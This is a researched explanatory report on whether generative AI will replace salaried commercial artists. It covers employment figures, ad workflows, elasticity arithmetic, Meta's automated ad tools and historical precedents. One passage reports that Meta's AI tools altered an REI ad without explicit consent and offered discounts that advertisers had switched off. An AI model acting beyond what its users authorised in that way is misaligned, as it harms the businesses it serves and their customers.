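# Will generative AI replace salaried commercial artists, and which advertising and content jobs are most exposed?

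## Who commercial artists are and how advertising images are made

Commercial art is the making of images, layouts and video for business use, such as advertisements, packaging, catalogues, book covers and game characters. A salaried commercial artist does this work on an employer's payroll. A freelancer sells similar work job by job, and a fine artist makes work mainly for collectors and galleries. In the 2020s generative AI, software that produces pictures, video and text from a written description or a sample image, became able to do much of what commercial artists do cheaply. Opinions differ on how this will affect their jobs. Employers may replace most of their staff artists, or cheaper images may lead companies to order so many more that artists stay busy. A third possibility is that a few people and firms gain while routine work shrinks. The outcome depends largely on where these artists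 work and how they spend their hours.

### Where they work and how many there are

The best-known employers are creative agencies, which devise and make advertising for clients. Many large agencies belong to holding companies such as WPP, Omnicom and Publicis, which also run production units that make finished images and film for several of their agencies. Advertisers also employ in-house teams. Content factories are studios that produce routine images, video or copy in large volumes at low unit cost. Publishers need artists for covers and pages, and game studios need them for characters and scenery.

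Most staff graphic designers work outside advertising agencies. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 212,720 graphic designers were on American payrolls in May 2023, of whom 23,530, or about 11 percent, worked in advertising, public relations and related services. Specialised design firms employed slightly more (24,500), while printers employed 16,420 and publishers 11,100. Together with management and technical consultancies, these were the five largest employing industries, but they accounted for only two in five staff designers. The rest worked in other industries, many of them presumably on in-house teams, so agency headcounts can show only part of what happens to the occupation.

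The Bureau counts each occupation in two ways. One count covers only employees, and Adobe's *The economic state of creative professions* (2026) reproduces it for nine creative occupations. Adobe sells software to these workers, but the numbers are official. The other count adds the self-employed and appears in the Bureau's career profiles *Art Directors*, *Photographers*, *Special Effects Artists and Animators*, *Craft and Fine Artists* and *Film and Video Editors and Camera Operators*. For designers, the self-employed shares below come from *Digital Designers*, a guide from the careers publisher Firsthand.

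| US occupation | Staff on payrolls, May 2025 | All jobs, with self-employed | Self-employed | Median staff pay, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic designers | 197,830 | 265,900 (2024) | about 18% | $62,960 |
| Web and digital interface designers | 113,330 | 128,900 (2024) | about 13% | $104,000 |
| Art directors | 53,070 | 135,000 (2024) | 62% | $114,850 |
| Photographers | about 48,000 (calculated) | 145,000 (2025) | 67% | $44,660 |
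| Camera operators | about 26,000 (calculated, 2024) | 36,400 (2024) | 29% | $68,810 (2024) |
| Film and video editors | 25,610 | 43,500 (2024) | 29% | $75,420 |
| Special effects artists and animators | 19,970 | 51,900 (2025) | 63% | $102,030 |
| Fine artists, including illustrators | 11,220 | 28,900 (2025) | 58% (with craft artists) | $55,490 |

The two calculated figures are the total minus the self-employed share. Excluding web designers, whose work is partly about how a site functions, the staff column adds up to about 380,000 jobs. The number of salaried commercial artists is probably well below that, because the column includes school photographers, television news crews and painters. Illustrators and retouchers are not listed separately.

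Most designers, video editors and camera operators hold staff jobs, but in art direction, photography and animation the typical worker is self-employed. The payroll count covers full-time and part-time employees but excludes the self-employed and partners in unincorporated firms, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Notes for May 2025 OEWS Estimates*. Its figures therefore wouldn't change if an agency stopped buying illustrations from freelancers. The two groups also overlap. According to *Graphic Designers*, an older career profile archived in 2008, about a quarter of designers were self-employed, and many others freelanced on top of a salaried job.

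### One campaign from brief to delivery

Suppose a supermarket chain wants to launch its own brand of coffee. It gives its agency a brief, a short document that sets out the product, the intended buyers, the budget and the date. An art director, usually paired with a copywriter, then looks for the concept, the single idea behind the whole campaign. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, art directors decide how to represent a concept visually, agree on a style with the client, draw up budgets and timelines, and direct the people who make the artwork. Graphic designers support them by researching the audience and preparing rough sketches, two of the 19 tasks listed on the *Graphic Designers* page of O*NET OnLine, the US government's database of occupations.

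Generative tools have changed this stage a good deal. A chatbot can propose fifty headlines and an image generator can make a plausible picture for each the same morning, but somebody still has to pick the idea and persuade the supermarket to pay for it. Nossi College of Art, in *Is Graphic Design Still a Good Career in 2026?*, says Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Canva's AI features have sharply cut the time needed for quick mock-ups, simple layout variants and substitutes for stock images, tasks that once kept beginners employed. This is the judgement of a school that trains designers, and a timed trial would be stronger evidence.

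If the campaign includes a film, a storyboard artist or animator next draws it as a row of frames, like a comic strip. An animatic is a rough film made by editing these frames together. Image generators can draw the frames, and video generators can make them move. The art director or film director decides the order of the shots and what each must show.

A photographer then plans the composition, lights the coffee and takes the pictures. For the film, camera operators choose lenses and equipment with the director, and an editor arranges the footage, often with an assistant who logs every shot. If the agency prefers a drawn campaign, an illustrator sketches the scene, draws it and colours it, commonly in software. AI can now do some of this work by generating the kitchen behind the cup, the whole picture or a short clip. In its 2026 profile of photographers, the Bureau expects AI images to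 replace some stock photography but expects companies to keep hiring commercial photographers for advertisements. In that year's profile of artists, it expects AI pictures to compete with illustrators, and in the one on animators, it expects AI to speed up some animation and effects tasks. It gives no measurements of time or money saved. A person also has to check that the packet in a generated picture matches the real product.

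After the shoot, most photographers retouch their own images, though larger studios may use a specialist retoucher. Retouching includes cropping the image, correcting the colour and removing blemishes. Editing software can now delete an object, extend a background or change the light from a typed instruction, all of which used to take careful work by hand. The retoucher still checks for errors the software introduces and decides when the picture is finished.

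A graphic designer then builds the layout, choosing the typeface and setting the size and position of the picture and text, and the art director reviews it. Design programs can suggest arrangements in seconds, but someone has to give them the brand's rules and notice when a headline can't be read from across a road.

After the client approves the master advertisement, designers adapt it into many sizes, formats, languages and variants. Ten formats in six languages with three alternative headlines make 180 files. In many studios, this work falls to junior designers or production artists, a job title that O*NET lists under graphic designers. Tools can resize, translate and swap elements across the whole batch, leaving people to check the results, including whether a German headline overflows its box. Finally, the designer prepares the files for the printer or media owner, writes any instructions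 the printer needs, and archives the work. Ordinary software had taken over much of this last step before generative AI arrived.

The tools are therefore used in nearly every step, but they contribute most to producing and reworking images. People still talk with the client, make the choices and give approval, and art directors do much of this work.

### Tasks, hours and posts

A tool can automate a task without removing a job. Suppose ten designers each spend a fifth of the week on adaptation, and software starts doing three quarters of that work. The team then needs 15 percent fewer hours, equal to one and a half full-time designers. The employer may ask for more versions or reduce overtime. In the O*NET survey, 55 percent of graphic designers reported a typical week of more than 40 hours. The employer may also leave a vacancy unfilled when someone resigns (attrition) or dismiss a designer.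 The choice depends a lot on how much work is coming in.

A job disappears when none of its tasks requires a separate person. This happens more easily to narrow jobs. Desktop publishers, for example, format text and graphics with page-layout software, and only 3,350 remained on US payrolls in May 2025. A broad job can also disappear if its remaining tasks move to a colleague, as when an art director generates a picture instead of commissioning one from a staff illustrator.

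The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Employment Projections* (2026), leans towards expecting slow change. It argues that occupations have tended to change gradually in the past because they are complex combinations of tasks and employers take time to work new technology into their business. A new technology may also alter the mix of tasks in an occupation without altering the overall demand for it. But the Bureau concedes in the same release that its methods would probably fail if technology began to advance much faster than it has in the past, and people disagree about whether AI is such a case.

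### Measuring exposure and effects

Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI can do or speed up, and it doesn't measure how many jobs will be lost. If a designer has 20 equally long tasks and AI can halve the time for 12 of them, exposure is 60 percent and the hours needed fall by 30 percent. The employer then decides how many designers to employ.

Researchers estimate exposure to AI either from judgements of what AI could do (theoretical exposure) or from records of what people use it for (observed exposure). In two well-known studies of theoretical exposure, a task counts as exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) combines the two approaches. It draws on work conversations with the company's Claude models and gives more weight to uses in which the AI does the task than to those in which it helps. Anthropic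 found that actual use covers only a fraction of what is feasible.

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics combined five measures of AI exposure, three theoretical and two observed, and sorted 831 occupations into four groups from low to very high exposure. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, the accompanying explanation, warns that exposure does not imply job loss. The groups are relative, so "high" means only high compared with other occupations.

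These scores are seriously incomplete for artists, because most of the five measures cover language models but not image and video generation, and the theoretical ones assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023. Such a score can reflect a designer's copywriting and audience research but not the fact that software can now make the picture, so it probably understates the exposure of illustrators and photographers. The Bureau's staff did consider image and video generators in the separate research behind its employment projections.

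Exposure describes what could happen to a job. To estimate what AI has done to employment, economists often use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Suppose jobs for illustrators fall by 15 percent over three years, while jobs in comparable occupations that AI hardly affects fall by 5 percent. The 5 percent is an estimate of how far illustrator jobs would have fallen without AI, so the estimated effect of AI is the remaining 10 percentage points. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) apply the method to 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. Their design controls for lasting differences between occupations and for shocks that hit all occupations in the same year.

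The result depends on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. This comparison is hard to make for commercial artists because advertising budgets have their own cycles, and the workers who most resemble artists, such as copywriters, also use generative AI.

### What "at scale" means

Replacement at scale here means a large and lasting fall in the total number of salaried posts, beyond layoffs at individual firms. A studio that doesn't replace ten designers who leave lowers the total as much as one that dismisses ten. A designer who moves from an agency to an advertiser's in-house team doesn't change the total. A publisher that turns its staff illustrators into freelancers lowers it even if the same people keep drawing the same pictures, so a fall in posts does not by itself prove that AI did the work.

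The word "lasting" matters because changes show up slowly in the official count. Each payroll estimate combines six rounds of employers' answers collected over three years, so the one for May 2025 includes answers from as far back as November 2022. The Congressional Research Service concludes in *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* that these data can show changes in an occupation only over three-year periods and do not capture the reasons for them. A sudden drop in the summer of 2026 would not show in full until the May 2029 estimates, the first to use only answers collected after the drop.

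## The case that most staff artists will be replaced

The case for a fall of that size rests on four premises, drawn from statements by technology executives, investors and critics of AI. Few of these people make the whole argument, and some would reject its conclusion.

1. The tools make images of acceptable quality. Alex Schultz, Meta's chief marketing officer, wrote in June 2026 that even experienced creatives could not tell AI-made advertisements from human ones in tests of direct response advertising, the kind that asks people to click or buy at once. The trade news site PPC Land (2026) reported the claim.
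2. They cost a small fraction of a person's time. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects AI to do most creative work for marketers "easily, nearly instantly and at almost no cost", a remark that reached a wider audience through Marketing AI Institute's *Sam Altman Says AI Will Handle "95%" of Marketing Work*. Tom May, a critic of the technology, complains in Creative Bloq that artists now hear their skills are available in a software package for $20 a month.
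3. They keep improving. In Stripe's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg*, recorded in 2025, Meta's chief executive observed that "all the things that we think are going to happen, happen sooner".
4. Buyers of routine images care mainly about price and speed. In Digiday's *Confessions of an agency founder and chief creative officer*, the anonymous founder describes clients who ask for an agency's "AI staffing plan" so that they can compare its cost with that of a plan built mostly on people.

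If all four hold, an employer that keeps its artists pays more than its competitors for work that customers don't value more. The argument holds even if software can't do a whole job, because one art director may be able to check the layouts and size variants that five designers used to make.

The founder who spoke to Digiday also heard private equity investors put this reasoning to a creative company. Staff were the company's largest expense, and the investors asked why it did not drop its junior creatives and give their routine work to AI. They believed agencies in the Asia-Pacific region were already doing this, though the founder admitted to knowing little about that market. The founder's own agency had not discussed such layoffs. This single anonymous account is evidence of pressure from investors, but not of actual cuts.

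### The cost of 180 display advertisements

Suppose the 180 files of the coffee campaign described earlier are all display advertisements, the pictures with text that appear on websites. An American graphic designer on the median staff pay of $62,960 costs about $30 an hour before benefits and office costs, so a $20 subscription costs as much as 40 minutes of the designer's time. The table uses these two prices, and its minutes per file are assumptions.

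| Method | Designer's time per file | Total hours | Pay | AI subscription | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer adapts every file | 15 minutes | 45 | $1,362 | none | $1,362 |
| AI adapts, designer checks quickly | 3 minutes | 9 | $272 | $20 | $292 |
| AI adapts, designer checks and repairs | 10 minutes | 30 | $908 | $20 | $928 |

AI cuts the cost by 79 percent and frees 36 hours, nearly a full working week, when its output needs only quick checks. If the output needs repairs, the cost saving drops to 32 percent. In both cases the designer's pay makes up more than nine tenths of the remaining cost, so the total depends far more on how often a person has to step in than on the price of the software.

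This can happen often. In *If AI Can Do the Work* (Creativepool, September 2026), Benjamin Hiorns describes impressive five-minute prototypes that turn into three-hour struggles to keep everything consistent. Three hours of a designer's time cost about $91, as much as four and a half months of the subscription. The second premise is therefore true of a generated image but only sometimes of a finished advertisement.

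### Advertisements made by the seller of the space

Some advertisers don't even pay the $20. In October 2023, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, introduced generative tools for advertisers, which Fortune (2023) reported would be free in Ads Manager, the company's self-service system for buying ads. Small shops and building contractors would be able to make images and video that usually take specialist staff. Meta can afford to give the tools away because it makes its money selling ad space. Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026).

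Artists may also lose their work even if their agency decides to keep them all, because the agency's clients get their advertisements from the company that sells them advertising space.

In a fully automatic version, the advertiser supplies a picture of the product, a budget and an aim, such as new customers. The system generates the images, video and text and chooses who sees them. It tests different versions, spends more of the budget on those that lead people to click or buy, and uses the results to generate the next round. Zuckerberg has talked of making and testing 4,000 versions of one advertisement, which no studio could do by hand at a price a small business would pay. Since the same company makes, places and measures the advertisement, the advertiser may need neither a creative agency nor a media agency.

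In June 2025, Reuters reported that Meta aimed to fully automate advertising with AI by the end of 2026 (*Meta aims to fully automate advertising with AI by 2026, WSJ reports*, 2025). Verdict noted that Meta's tools at the time could only vary existing advertisements and slightly adjust their targeting.

Meta added most of the missing parts in 2026. It opened its AI business assistant, which recommends campaign changes, to all advertisers and agencies, according to EMARKETER's *Meta expands AI business assistant to all advertisers*. In June it gave selected advertisers a tool that generates new advertisements in a brand's own style, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*. The tool learns this style from the brand's earlier advertisements and analyses which of them worked. At the same time, Meta extended its automatic translation of video voiceovers, which is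 adaptation work, to 11 more languages.

In October, Meta announced plans to let its assistant generate images and text, alter the targeting and even change the budget, according to Hutchinson's *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026* (2026). Other new features let advertisers set up a campaign through conversation and turn still images into video, the Brazilian trade publication Meio & Mensagem reported in *Meta lança ferramentas e agentes de IA para anunciantes* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026) describes a video tool that produces versions with different lengths, captions, sound and end scenes. Meta was still testing the function that lets a brand upload its guidelines. A few weeks before the deadline, it had nearly all the pieces of an automatic system, though not all of them were open to every advertiser.

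Meta is the best-documented case, but not the only one. PPC Land found that nearly every large advertising platform released AI products around the Cannes Lions festival in June 2026, and its coverage of the week included Google and OpenAI.

The number of staff artists this route threatens is harder to estimate. According to Schultz, more than 8 million advertisers use Meta's generative tools. Many of them are probably small businesses that never employed an artist, so the tools replace the owner's own efforts or an occasional freelancer. Zuckerberg said in the Stripe conversation that a company that works with a creative agency will "probably keep doing that", while one that was "hacking something together" will get thousands of automatic versions. Large advertisers could also be affected, because Meta is connecting its new tool to WPP Open, WPP's software platform, so that agencies can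 generate advertisements for their clients with it. The agency then keeps the client but needs fewer hours from its designers for the same campaign.

A platform can also replace only the work that runs on it. Most staff designers work outside advertising agencies. In-house teams make online advertisements too, but they also design packaging, book covers and shop displays, which Meta's system doesn't do.

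### Three forecasts and who gains from them

In *Future Unscripted*, the consultancy CVL Economics (2024) forecast that generative AI would disrupt 203,800 American entertainment jobs by 2026. In November and December 2023, it surveyed 300 executives and managers in six industries, including film, games and publishing but not advertising. Almost two thirds expected AI to help consolidate or replace job titles in their division within three years. CVL based its estimate, which excludes freelancers, on these expectations and on earlier research into which tasks AI could do.

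The Los Angeles Times (2024) explained that a job counts as "disrupted" when AI leads to a significant number of its tasks being consolidated, replaced or eliminated. The person doing the job may therefore stay employed. CVL sometimes calls the same jobs "displaced", which sounds much worse. Its figures for artists are also milder than the headline. In film, television and animation, about a quarter of the leaders named graphic designers as vulnerable, and about 15 percent named illustrators, storyboard artists or animators.

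Three quarters of respondents said that generative AI had already supported the elimination, reduction or consolidation of jobs in their division. That is hard to reconcile with the survey's finding that only 25 percent of the businesses had an AI programme in place, while another 47 percent were planning one or in the early stages. Some respondents may have counted cuts they expected, or cuts they made for other reasons.

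The Animation Guild, a union, and the Concept Art Association helped commission the study, and according to NAB Amplify, the sponsors meant to use it in contract negotiations. That doesn't make the survey wrong, but the sponsors had an interest in a high number because workers' groups bargain better for protection when the threat looks large.

CVL's three-year forecast period is nearly over, but the forecast is hard to check because official statistics don't record which jobs have been disrupted. Several executives interviewed for McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production* thought AI output was not yet good enough to cause meaningful disruption. This suggests that CVL's respondents expected too much disruption too soon, at least in film and television.

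Altman's forecast became widely known in early March 2024 through a book by the marketing executives Adam Brotman and Andy Sack. They had asked him what artificial general intelligence (AGI) would mean for people who make campaigns for consumer brands. He said AI would do "95% of what marketers use agencies, strategists, and creative professionals for today". He said the results would be "free, instant, and nearly perfect", and that AI would probably also test the campaigns on real or simulated focus groups.

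Altman was describing a world with AGI, a condition the Marketing AI Institute's headline left out. By AGI he meant AI that can make new scientific breakthroughs on its own, and he expected it in "5 years, give or take, maybe slightly longer", which means around 2029 or later. His 95 percent is a share of the work, not of the jobs. OpenAI sells the kind of software that would do this work, so it gains when marketers believe him.

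So far, generative AI is fast but far from perfect. Hiorns describes a client who can ask ChatGPT on a Monday morning for 30 campaign ideas, with pictures, translations and a presentation to explain the strategy. He also describes an image whose fourth version no longer shows the product.

Zuckerberg went furthest in the spring of 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*. He said a business would state its objective and connect its bank account, and then "you don't need any creative" (the trade's word for the images, video and text of an advertisement). The trade press soon reported the remark, for instance in Makari (2025), *Zuckerberg says AI could 'redefine' Meta's ad business*, on 5 May. But in the same answer, Zuckerberg said that advertisers could always bring their own material and that he expected advertising to take a larger share of the economy.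 In the Stripe conversation, he conceded that a business with its own creative might get better results, and he preferred to think of AI as a way for each employee to get more done.

Meta would benefit directly, since businesses could spend the money they no longer pay agencies on Instagram ads. Zuckerberg's forecast about the technology has held up well, given what Meta released in 2026. But he didn't forecast how many artists would lose their jobs, and the growth of Meta's tools doesn't show how many will.

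### What the premises leave out

A picture can look as if a person made it and still be unusable because it shows the product incorrectly. In June 2026, the American outdoor retailer REI withdrew an Instagram advertisement after people mocked its bicycle, which had two sets of handlebars. According to Carscoops' *Meta's AI Gave An REI Bike Ad Two Sets Of Handlebars* (2026), the advertisement had run for a week before anyone caught the mistake. Schultz's point that professionals can't tell AI advertisements from human ones doesn't address this kind of error.

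Meta also reported in June that each dollar spent on its advertising brought in an average of $4.13 in sales, 25 percent more than in 2022. The study used a strong method, randomised experiments on more than a million campaigns. But Meta had also improved how it ranks and delivers advertisements, so the increase doesn't show that generated images sell better than an artist's.

The low price leaves out approvals and legal clearance, which means checking that the company can prove its claims and has the rights to every photograph, face and piece of music. Approval also takes longer when there are more versions. A client who looked at each of Zuckerberg's 4,000 versions for ten seconds would need 11 hours. The client could approve a set of rules instead of the finished pictures, but then customers may see advertisements that nobody at the company has seen.

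This makes accountability difficult, whereas an agency with a named art director at least gives the client someone to call. Clubic's *Une enseigne de sport critiquée pour une pub IA sur Instagram* (2026) recounts that REI accused Meta of altering its original picture with an AI tool switched on without REI's explicit consent, and that Meta put the responsibility back on REI. In November, Hutchinson's *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts* (2026) covered reports that Meta's tools had offered customers discounts even when the advertiser had turned promotions off. A retailer then has to honour a price it never agreed to or explain to customers why it won't.

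Supporters of the replacement view can reply that newer systems are taking on parts of this work. Meta's June tool learns a brand's style from its earlier advertisements, which should help with consistency, and brands will be able to add their written guidelines. Meta is also testing a way for teams to comment on and approve changes inside the tool. Similar software could flag an unproven claim or a missing licence. These functions may well prevent errors like the double handlebars, but someone still has to approve the changes, and it remains unsettled who pays when a mistake gets through.

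A better reply for the replacement view is that art directors, account managers, lawyers and the client's own marketing staff handle most approvals and clearance and take most of the responsibility for mistakes. Junior designers and retouchers do much less of this work. Even if AI never takes over these tasks, they will save few of the jobs of people who adapt layouts and clean up photographs all day.

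A local shop may well care only about price and speed, since few people will notice an odd picture, but it rarely employs an artist. A national retailer employs more artists and has more to lose if the public mocks its pictures. The fourth premise is therefore most convincing where there are the fewest salaried jobs to replace. The hardest cases are the large volumes of catalogue pictures and resized advertisements that big companies order but hardly anyone looks at closely.

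The argument also assumes that employers will use the time they save to cut jobs. In the cheaper AI example above, one batch of 180 files takes the designer 9 hours instead of 45. If the lower price led the supermarket to order five batches, the designer would still work 45 hours.

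## The case that cheaper production will create more work

Many economists, agency executives and software companies expect advertisers to behave like that supermarket. They think firms buy far fewer images than they could use because each one takes a designer's or photographer's time. Once the price falls, a chain that ran one coffee advertisement nationwide may order a different one for every region, season and type of customer. Its artists would keep their jobs but spend less time making pictures and more time instructing the software and checking the results.

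In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons pointed out that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, an effect economists now call the Jevons paradox. *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, expects the same to happen to professional work. Slok calls this the "Jevons employment effect", though his examples are law, accounting and consulting. The Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* describes a related argument that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made in May 2026. If AI automates 90 percent of a job, he argued, people do the remaining 10 percent, and that part may grow to fill the day.

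Some people in advertising agree. *The new job titles AI is generating for adland*, from the British agency trade body the IPA, quotes Brandon Kaplan, chief operating officer of the agency McCann New York, who calls AI a "redistribution" technology that changes where people put their effort. In *CMOs’ “AI Creative Leap”*, the research firm Forrester expects AI to absorb drafts, adaptations and translations first. Creative staff would then design the systems that generate advertisements and edit the output.

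The most detailed evidence about artists comes from Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026). Adobe concludes that work is moving towards choosing among options, directing, dealing with clients and taking responsibility for the result. In its April 2026 survey, 58 percent of American photo professionals said they made substantial use of generative AI to remove distracting backgrounds, but only 8 percent used it to set up cameras and lights. Fewer than a quarter of American creative professionals used it in reviews with collaborators.

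These answers show where artists use AI. But Adobe asked artists only once, so it can't tell whether they now spend more hours on direction than before. Adobe also has a commercial interest in artists keeping their jobs and using AI. It does say that its research doesn't predict long-term employment, and it reports the awkward finding that several artists were making fewer social media posts because some clients now generated their own.

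### The arithmetic of demand

Whether cheaper images save jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) uses a simple model of a competitive market in which labour is the only cost. Suppose AI lets each artist make k times as many images for the same pay, and the elasticity, e, stays constant.

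1. Each image now takes 1/k of the labour, so its price falls to 1/k of what it was.
2. Customers respond by buying k^e times as many images.
3. Each artist makes k times as many, so the number of artists needed changes by a factor of k^e ÷ k, or k^(e−1).

If each artist makes four times as much, the results are as follows.

| Elasticity | Price of an image | Images bought | Artists needed |
|---|---|---|---|
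| 0.5 | a quarter | 2 times as many | half as many |
| 1 | a quarter | 4 times as many | the same number |
| 1.5 | a quarter | 8 times as many | twice as many |

An elasticity above 1 therefore adds jobs, and one below 1 removes them. This rule can fail because artists' pay is rarely the whole price. An agency also charges for account managers, offices, software and profit. Suppose artists' labour makes up half the price and the rest doesn't change. If each artist then makes four times as many images, the price falls only to 0.5 + 0.5/4, or 0.625 of its original level. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy about 2.02 times as many images, so the number of artists needed falls to about 0.51 of the original.

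With the other costs included, the same elasticity that doubled the number of jobs in the table halves it. Keeping all the artists would require an elasticity of almost 3. Better software would cut more jobs, because the other costs keep the price from falling much further. If each artist produced ten times as much, only about a quarter of the jobs would remain. The results are the same for an agency that has no other costs but keeps half of the saving as profit, since its price also falls only to 0.625 of its original level when each artist's output quadruples.

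OpenAI has tried to estimate the elasticity of demand for more than 900 occupations. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) ranks graphic designers among the occupations with the most elastic demand, and Kollmeyer reports in *Even OpenAi's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated* that the study includes graphic design and the creative arts among the fields that could grow with AI. The estimates come from one of OpenAI's own language models rather than from sales data. OpenAI asked the model how much more customers would buy over two to three years if the price of each occupation's output fell by 10 percent. Richmond describes elasticity as the "least directly observed" part of the study and warns that AI could make some output so abundant that employment falls even where demand is elastic. The scale on which OpenAI plots its estimates ends at 1.8, well below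 the 3 needed when labour is half the price.

Elastic demand also saves jobs only if the extra work needs people. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) therefore gives a second condition for the Jevons effect, which is that technology cannot easily replace human skill. Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that employers have the strongest reason to automate jobs with few tasks, because doing so saves the whole salary. A production artist who mainly resizes advertisements has such a job, and even a tenfold rise in orders would not help this person if software resized and checked them all. An art director has more varied work and could gain from the same orders.

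### Desktop publishing and photography

Bessen also shows that elasticity can fall as a product gets cheaper. During the nineteenth century, American cotton workers became nearly 30 times as productive, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills hired more people. Later, most customers had enough cloth and bought little more when prices fell further. Mills that wove broad fabrics employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and only 16,000 in 2011, though foreign trade caused some of this loss. Employment in steel rose and fell in a similar way.

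Many small businesses could never afford an artist, so they may still want far more images than they have. A multinational that already produces thousands of advertisements is probably closer to having enough. But the small businesses with the most unmet demand can use the free tools in Meta's advertising system instead of hiring an artist, which weakens the argument that cheaper production will create more work for artists.

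Desktop publishing is a closer precedent. From the mid-1980s, page-layout software let one person at a computer do the work of typesetters and of paste-up artists, who glued strips of text and pictures onto boards. The printing trade site WhatTheyThink compared American employment in 1987 with that of about 20 years later, using mostly government statistics.

| Group | 1987 | About 20 years later | Change |
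|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of prepress firms (typesetting, colour separation and platemaking) | 70,000 | 25,000 | −45,000 |
| Staff of graphic design firms | 52,000 | 73,000 | +21,000 |
| Freelance graphic designers | about 4,000 | 90,000 | +86,000 |

The number of people in graphic design nearly tripled, which is good evidence that cheaper production can create work. But freelancers made up four fifths of the increase. Prepress and design firms together had 122,000 staff in 1987 and 98,000 two decades later, a fall of about a fifth. Some salaried designers probably found jobs in publishing, which added 124,000 employees, or advertising, which added about 40,000, so the total number of salaried designers may have grown. These figures are rough because official statistics had no separate category for graphic design firms in 1987. The growth of the web also created work for designers.

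The new jobs didn't necessarily go to the people who had lost the old ones. An article from the World Economic Forum (2016) says designers took over from typesetters because designers with computers were more productive. The old trade shrank slowly, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics still counted 30,270 prepress technicians in May 2019.

Desktop publishing also created an occupation that later declined. There were 14,600 desktop publishers in 2016, and *Job Outlook for Desktop Publishers* forecast a 14 percent fall by 2026. By May 2025 only 3,350 were on payrolls, a much steeper fall even allowing for the self-employed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects a further 14 percent fall by 2035 as designers and editors do more of this work themselves.

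Photography is the other common example. Jules Love, who trains agencies to use AI, claims that digital cameras and Photoshop led to more photographers, designers and filmmakers than ever. The IPA quotes the claim without any figures. The desktop publishing numbers support it for designers, but it is less clear for photographers. Digital cameras made each picture cheaper, but someone still had to take it. A stock library, which licenses the same photograph to many customers, lets companies use more pictures without ordering more shoots.

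Like a stock library, an image generator lets a marketing assistant get a picture without hiring a photographer. The number of pictures in use is therefore a poor measure of the number of jobs. Most photographers are self-employed, so even if the profession grew, it might add few salaried jobs.

### Whether advertising budgets can pay for more

Advertisers have to pay for all this extra content. When labour is the only cost, production spending changes by the same factor as the number of artists, k^(e−1). In the table's case where the number of artists doubles, advertisers must therefore spend twice as much on production, even though each image costs a quarter as much. If production spending stays the same, the number of artists can at best stay the same, and any of that money spent on AI software leaves less for them.

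A World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) survey of 50 global brands found that production took an average of 19 percent of marketing budgets, down from 24 percent before the pandemic (Forcetti, 2025, *WFA research reveals new trends showing how brands are responding to changes*). Doubling production at the same unit cost would raise its share of a fixed budget to 38 percent. The brands were still in the early stages of using generative AI, so the tools probably don't explain much of the fall. But nearly two thirds of respondents expected to make more social media content, which shows that companies can plan to increase output even when production takes a smaller share of their budgets than it used to.

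Production's share of advertising budgets has risen before. When television dominated, advertisers expected to spend about a tenth as much on production as on media, the space and time in which advertisements run. The consultancy TrinityP3 later saw ratios of 50 percent or more. Its paper *Working vs Non-Working Marketing Spend in the AI Era* explains that this happened because advertisers spread their media money over more channels while production costs stayed the same. The higher ratio didn't mean more money for artists.

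Overall budgets aren't growing much either. Gartner (2026) surveyed 401 marketing leaders, mostly at companies with revenue above $1 billion, and found that marketing budgets averaged 7.8 percent of revenue, up from 7.7 percent the year before. The leaders planned to spend 15.3 percent of their budgets on AI. WFA's *Media Budgets set to grow in 2026* (2025), however, reports that 46 percent of global marketers expect their total spending to rise.

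Worldwide advertising revenue has grown faster than these company budgets. A 2025 forecast reported by LBBOnline put that year's growth at 6 percent, for a total of $1.08 trillion. But under the same forecast, platforms such as TikTok and YouTube would earn more than half of the advertising revenue that depends on content. Users make much of the content on these platforms, so a large share of the growth may never reach staff artists.

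If AI does save money on production, advertisers can spend it on more images, on media or on something else. Gartner's surveys show how marketing leaders divided their budgets in 2025 (published by Chief Marketer) and 2026 (published by MediaPost).

| Share of marketing budget | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid media | 30.6% | 31.4% |
| Labour | 21.9% | 24.5% |
| Marketing technology | 22.4% | 19.4% |
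| Agencies | 20.7% | 19.2% |

Gartner's *CMO Spend in 2026* attributes the increase in media spending to cuts in agency spending. Yet labour's share of budgets rose by more than three times as many percentage points as media's, which Marketing Dive took as a sign that companies were investing in people. The labour increase is the best budget evidence for the optimistic view, and it is surprising because 39 percent of the leaders had told Gartner (2025) that they wanted to cut labour spending. However, the labour category covers the whole marketing department, including managers and analysts, and some of the increase may come from in-house designers replacing agency ones.

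Some companies want to keep the savings. Mondelez, which makes Cadbury chocolate, has invested more than $40 million in an AI tool for advertisements and wants to use AI to cut its agency fees, Jessica DiNapoli reported. It is unclear how common this is. PwC's *From efficiency to reinvestment* notes that many companies can't track how much of their AI savings they put into growth and how much goes to profit or comes from cutting staff.

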